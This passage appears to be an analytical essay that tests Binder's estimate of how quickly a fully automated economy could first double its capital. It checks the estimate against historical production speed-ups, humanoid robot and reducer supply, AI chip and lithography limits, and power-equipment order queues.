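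Whether people would save half of output is hard to predict. Binder expects that a military race would raise saving, while attractive new products and the fear that nobody will survive to enjoy the returns would lower it. People who saved 60–80% would be consuming more within a few years than people who saved much less. But the industries that make capital goods can only expand so fast, so the objection that more investment can't always speed growth is right once saving exceeds about 70%.

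The model also gives a single planner control of every industry and lets it see the whole path in advance. Real investors would have to guess which factories to build, and some would wait to see whether the boom was real. The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This seems right for the transition model in particular, which finds the fastest feasible route rather than predicting the one people would take.

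Binder points out two simplifications that bias the model's speed in opposite directions. The model assumes that automation already works well everywhere at the start, which makes the transition look too quick. It also starts from today's mix of industries, which makes the transition look too slow, because the economy would probably have shifted somewhat towards making more capital goods before AI could do every job.

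### Human workers directed by AI

Production might also grow before there are many robots. AI could take over design, planning and management, and then guide people through physical work they had never done. Davidson and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* that this could raise physical output perhaps tenfold. If so, the increase would fill much of the gap that Binder's model leaves in the first few years.

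A tenfold rise in output looks too high. Suppose AI did all the office work and enough office workers moved to factories and building sites to double the physical workforce. The larger workforce would have to share the existing machines, so output would rise by a factor of about 1.6, according to the formula in Erdil and Besiroglu's digital-worker model.

Better management would add to this. A generous factor of 1.5, the whole gap between average and 90th-percentile plants in Binder's data, brings the total to 2.4. Using Davidson and Hadshar's highest guess, a factor of four, instead brings the total to 6.5.

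Running plants day and night would get roughly 40% more out of the same equipment, judging by its effect on the von Neumann growth rate. Multiplying by this too gives a factor of about nine, but that counts some of the gain twice, because the extra workers would be the ones staffing the night shifts. A tenfold increase in output would also need far more electricity and metal, and utilities are the slowest to expand in Binder's model.

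A factor of 2.4 would still make a big difference. Spread over five years, it would raise physical output by about 19% a year, at a time when automated industry was still small. The gain would be one-off, because there are only so many office workers to move. But if much of the extra output were machinery and power plants, the automated economy would start from a larger base, and its first doubling would come sooner.

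## How fast robots, factories, chips and power supply have been built

Binder thinks industry would most plausibly take four to five years to double for the first time once machines could do all the work. That estimate comes from a model, and records of how fast real industries have expanded offer a way to check it.

### Robot output and sudden demand

The Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that yearly output was doubling every six months. They made far more robotic arms, about 570,000, but arm production takes around eight years to double.

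If the humanoid trend continued, factories would make about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière doubt this projection, because going from hundreds of robots to thousands is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work. Four-legged robots are a better guide, because companies buy them for inspection and security. Their output reached about 81,000 in 2025, doubling every ten months. The world's total stock of robots grows much more slowly, and its most recent doubling took six years, according to Forethought.

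None of these trends shows what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. For that, Denain and Rivière look at products for which demand jumped, mostly because of war. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year before and after the jump.

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
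| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times, a range that excludes rubber at one end and drones at the other. If today's trends sped up by that much, the more established kinds of robot would double every 10 to 16 months. That estimate is slightly too fast for robotic arms, which would take nearly 20 months to double with a speed-up of 1.4.

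After the jump, output of every product in the table grew by more than 30% a year, so factories can expand that fast when demand for one product is strong enough. But the United States made many of its military vehicles by converting car plants, which reduced car production. An economy can't double its total output by switching plants from one product to another. The rubber industry had little to convert, and building it from almost nothing took four years, even with government money and wartime urgency.

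### Factories and gears

Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Construction took 168 days, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and much of the remaining work in a new factory is installing and testing the production line. Denain and Rivière think builders in China could finish a factory in 6 to 9 months at best with unlimited money, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an old one is quicker, and Ford took 8 to 10 months to refit a large plant in Louisville to make electric vehicles.

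Binder's main estimates assume an average lag of six months between spending money on a building and finishing it. Builders spend the money gradually, so the average lag is about half the construction time. A six-month lag therefore means that a factory takes a year to build, which is normal in China. Western construction times would double the lag, but this would lower Binder's estimated growth rate only from 0.66 to 0.59, before any allowance for mining or consumption.

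The amount of building also looks manageable. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. Denain and Rivière extrapolate the floor space from one plant, Agility's RoboFab, by assuming it will reach 6,000 robots a year. It makes at most 500 a year, and Agility aims for 10,000. Car plants produce about as many vehicles per square foot as Denain and Rivière assume for robots, which makes the assumption easier to accept.

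Parts are a tighter limit, especially precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the kind used in load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and a humanoid needs six. Even if robot makers bought every one, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 figure. The supply of a second kind of reducer, common in elbows, sets the same limit.

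More dexterous robots would need more reducers. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers followed, the number of reducers per robot could triple. But reducers are much easier to make than chips. Making them requires accuracy to a few thousandths of a millimetre but no dust-free rooms, and Chinese firms are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think it could rise 10- to 30-fold if demand jumped. The supply of other parts would also have to grow, because today's supply of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders is enough for only about 1.25 million humanoids a year.

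Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where demand jumps at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible, but that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. An estimate based only on the historical speed-ups would have been 10 to 30 million.

Even 10 million robots a year would replace only a small share of the billions of people who do physical work. Binder assumes that one robot does the work of about four people, so a year's output would replace 40 million workers. If output then doubled every year, manufacturers would need about five more years to make 500 million robots, enough to replace two billion workers. Binder's four to five years begin when automation already works throughout the economy, so a shortage of robots could delay the start.

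The scenario leaves out robots that build other robots, and it assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. Both choices make the expansion slower than it would be with very capable AI. They matter less at first, because people have to make the first few million robots before robots can do much of the building.

### Chips and the machines that make them

AI computing has grown much faster than robotics. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of data updated in November 2026. Epoch AI also reports roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025.

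Some of this growth comes from better chips. Somala, also at Epoch AI, finds that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives spending growth of nearly 70% a year after inflation, which is still more than twice the 30% threshold.

The chip industry as a whole is growing far more slowly than AI firms' use of chips. SEMI, its trade association, projects that capacity for the most advanced chips will grow by 14% a year. TechInsights, a research firm, puts growth in the whole chip market at 11% after inflation. AI firms have therefore expanded partly by taking a larger share of the industry's output, which they can't do indefinitely.

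The scarcest equipment may soon be extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a summary of an interview with Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts ASML's output at about 70 machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030, when the company will have made about 700 in total. If output rises steadily, about half of those 700 will arrive between 2027 and 2030. The stock would then double in four years, growing about 19% a year.

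By the same account, 3.5 machines can support a gigawatt of AI chips, so 700 could support 200 gigawatts if they made only AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. AI firms could therefore double their computing a few more times by taking chipmaking capacity from phones and laptops. After that, their computing could grow only as fast as chipmaking, apart from improvements in the chips.

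Other shortages limit chip production before lithography does. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor, was the main constraint on AI chips through 2025. Somala finds that it now makes up 63% of their component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. Patel expects clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, to be the biggest bottleneck in chipmaking in 2026 and 2027, according to LongPort, an investor news site.

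In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip plant expects that even with humanoid robots and AI that did all office work at ten times human speed, growth in advanced chip capacity would rise only from 14% to 17–18% over the next two to three years. A plant takes two to four years to build, and a lithography machine takes seven to nine months to assemble and install. A wafer can take months to go through thousands of steps, and engineers have historically needed one to two years of real production to find and fix the faults in a new process.

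These are good reasons to expect a slow start, but they don't explain the 14%. A firm that needs three years to build a plant can still build ten at once, so the growth rate depends on how many plants firms start, and firms have been cautious. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that yearly investment at TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, was roughly flat for several years after a big increase in 2021. The engineer also admits that the 20–30% improvement is a guess.

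It is also unclear how much full automation would help. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt expect a shortage of skilled people to limit chipmaking through 2034, and full automation would remove that limit. The Samsung engineer thinks technicians are easy enough to train and that equipment is the constraint. If so, automation would not help chip plants much until it sped up ASML and its suppliers.

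### Whether chips would hold back everything else

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips might be the main obstacle to doubling all capital. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the capital in an economy suited to fast growth, and that industry could make up for long lead times by expanding chip production. The reader answered that nobody knows whether more spending can rapidly scale up such a complex industry. The reader still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely, and said chips might not become the bottleneck until around the fourth doubling.

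Binder is right about an economy that is already growing steadily. All electronics make up 6.4% of output in the model's fastest-growing economy, compared with 1.1% today, and data centres make up 0.5%. A sector this small can be made larger than it would otherwise need to be without taking much from the rest of the economy.

At Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year, compounded continuously, an economy becomes almost six times as large in three years. If a chip plant takes three years to build, firms have to start enough plants today for an industry almost six times its present size. They would also need enough lithography machines to equip those plants, but the stock of machines is on course to grow by only about 19% a year.

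How much chip supply limits growth depends mostly on how much computing an AI worker needs. Binder assumes that a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips can replace about 130 people. By Epoch AI's count, Broadcom alone shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, enough to replace about 32 million workers on Binder's assumption. Six quarters of such shipments could replace the whole US workforce, so chips would hardly be a bottleneck if Binder is right.

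But estimates of the computing needed to match a brain range over a factor of 10,000. If an AI worker needed ten times as much as Binder assumes, Broadcom's quarter would replace only 3 million people. Binder concedes that needing a thousand times as much could slow growth badly, but expects costs to fall too quickly for this to last. That seems plausible, though the shortage would be worst in the first years after AI could do every job, when the first doubling is supposed to happen. Another reader suggested that chips with larger features could ease the shortage somewhat, because they would be much easier to produce in quantity than the most advanced ones.

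### One fast industry and a whole economy

The growth of AI computing is weak evidence of how fast everything could grow at once. Patel's firm forecast that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft would together invest about $600 billion in 2026, or roughly 0.5% of world output. A 70% rise in that investment in one year would add about 0.35 percentage points to world growth.

A small industry can also draw on savings, workers and electricity from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that investment by five large cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would need outside money to keep up the pace. The world economy as a whole could not do the same, because it has no outside lender. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* points out that the chip industry has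 grown faster than the world economy for decades, using its own improved hardware to do so, without setting off explosive growth.

The records for whole countries are much lower. South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13.2% a year at its peak, and China's electricity output by about 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007, according to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an essay by a software engineer. Both rates, like China's overall growth, are less than half of what explosive growth would require.

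The engineer doesn't think the Korean and Chinese records set a limit, because much of the cost of complex equipment is skilled labour somewhere in the supply chain. An MRI scanner costs over $1 million largely because specialists make its magnet in small numbers, using equipment that other specialists also made in small numbers. If AI did that work, the same savings would buy more scanners. This is a sound reason to expect automation to beat those records, but it doesn't show by how much. Even with workers replaced at every stage of the supply chain, Binder estimates that energy supply would grow only about 17% a year during its first doubling if people save half of output.

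### Queues for power equipment

Buyers wait years for transformers and turbines because their orders sit in queues, and Binder leaves these waits out of the construction lags. Once a factory starts making a large transformer, it needs only about three months to finish.

Even so, a buyer at the back of the queue has no transformer in the meantime. How long the queue lasts depends on how fast the suppliers grow. Suppose they make enough equipment each year to expand the power system by 5%. At a constant pace, they would take 20 years to double it. If their output grows at a continuous rate h, doubling takes

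T = (1/h) × ln(1 + 20h)

The 5% is only an illustration, and the formula leaves out the replacement of old equipment. The table shows the result if power-equipment makers expanded as fast as some of the other industries have or expect to.

| Yearly growth in suppliers' output | Industry with that record or forecast | Time to double the power system |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | Advanced chip plants | 9.8 years |
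| 32% | Drones in the Ukraine war | 6.8 years |
| 70% | US and EU artillery shells | 4.6 years |
| 180% | US fighter planes | 3.0 years |

A three-month manufacturing time makes little difference to any of these. To double the power system in Binder's four to five years, turbine and transformer makers would have to expand about as fast as Western artillery shell makers did after Russia invaded Ukraine.

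A lack of money probably wouldn't stop turbine makers from expanding. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that together they invest only about $5 billion a year. If data-centre owners paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of generation, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. Power is only about 7% of a data centre's cost, so paying double to get it sooner could easily be worthwhile.

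Suppliers have reason to hesitate before expanding. Wartime production collapsed as soon as demand ended, and a firm that tripled its turbine plants would have the same problem if AI orders stopped. Some suppliers still plan to invest more. ASML announced plans for more lithography capacity in mid-2026 and TSMC raised its investment forecast, according to Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investor newsletter. Large advance payments would persuade more suppliers to expand, but new turbine plants take time to build, and the backlog of turbine orders keeps growing until they open.

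Binder's transition model accounts for only part of this delay, because it groups turbine makers with other machinery makers, whose combined output doubles within months. If turbine plants can't expand as quickly as machine shops, the first doubling of the power supply would take longer than Binder estimates, even if each turbine is quick to make.
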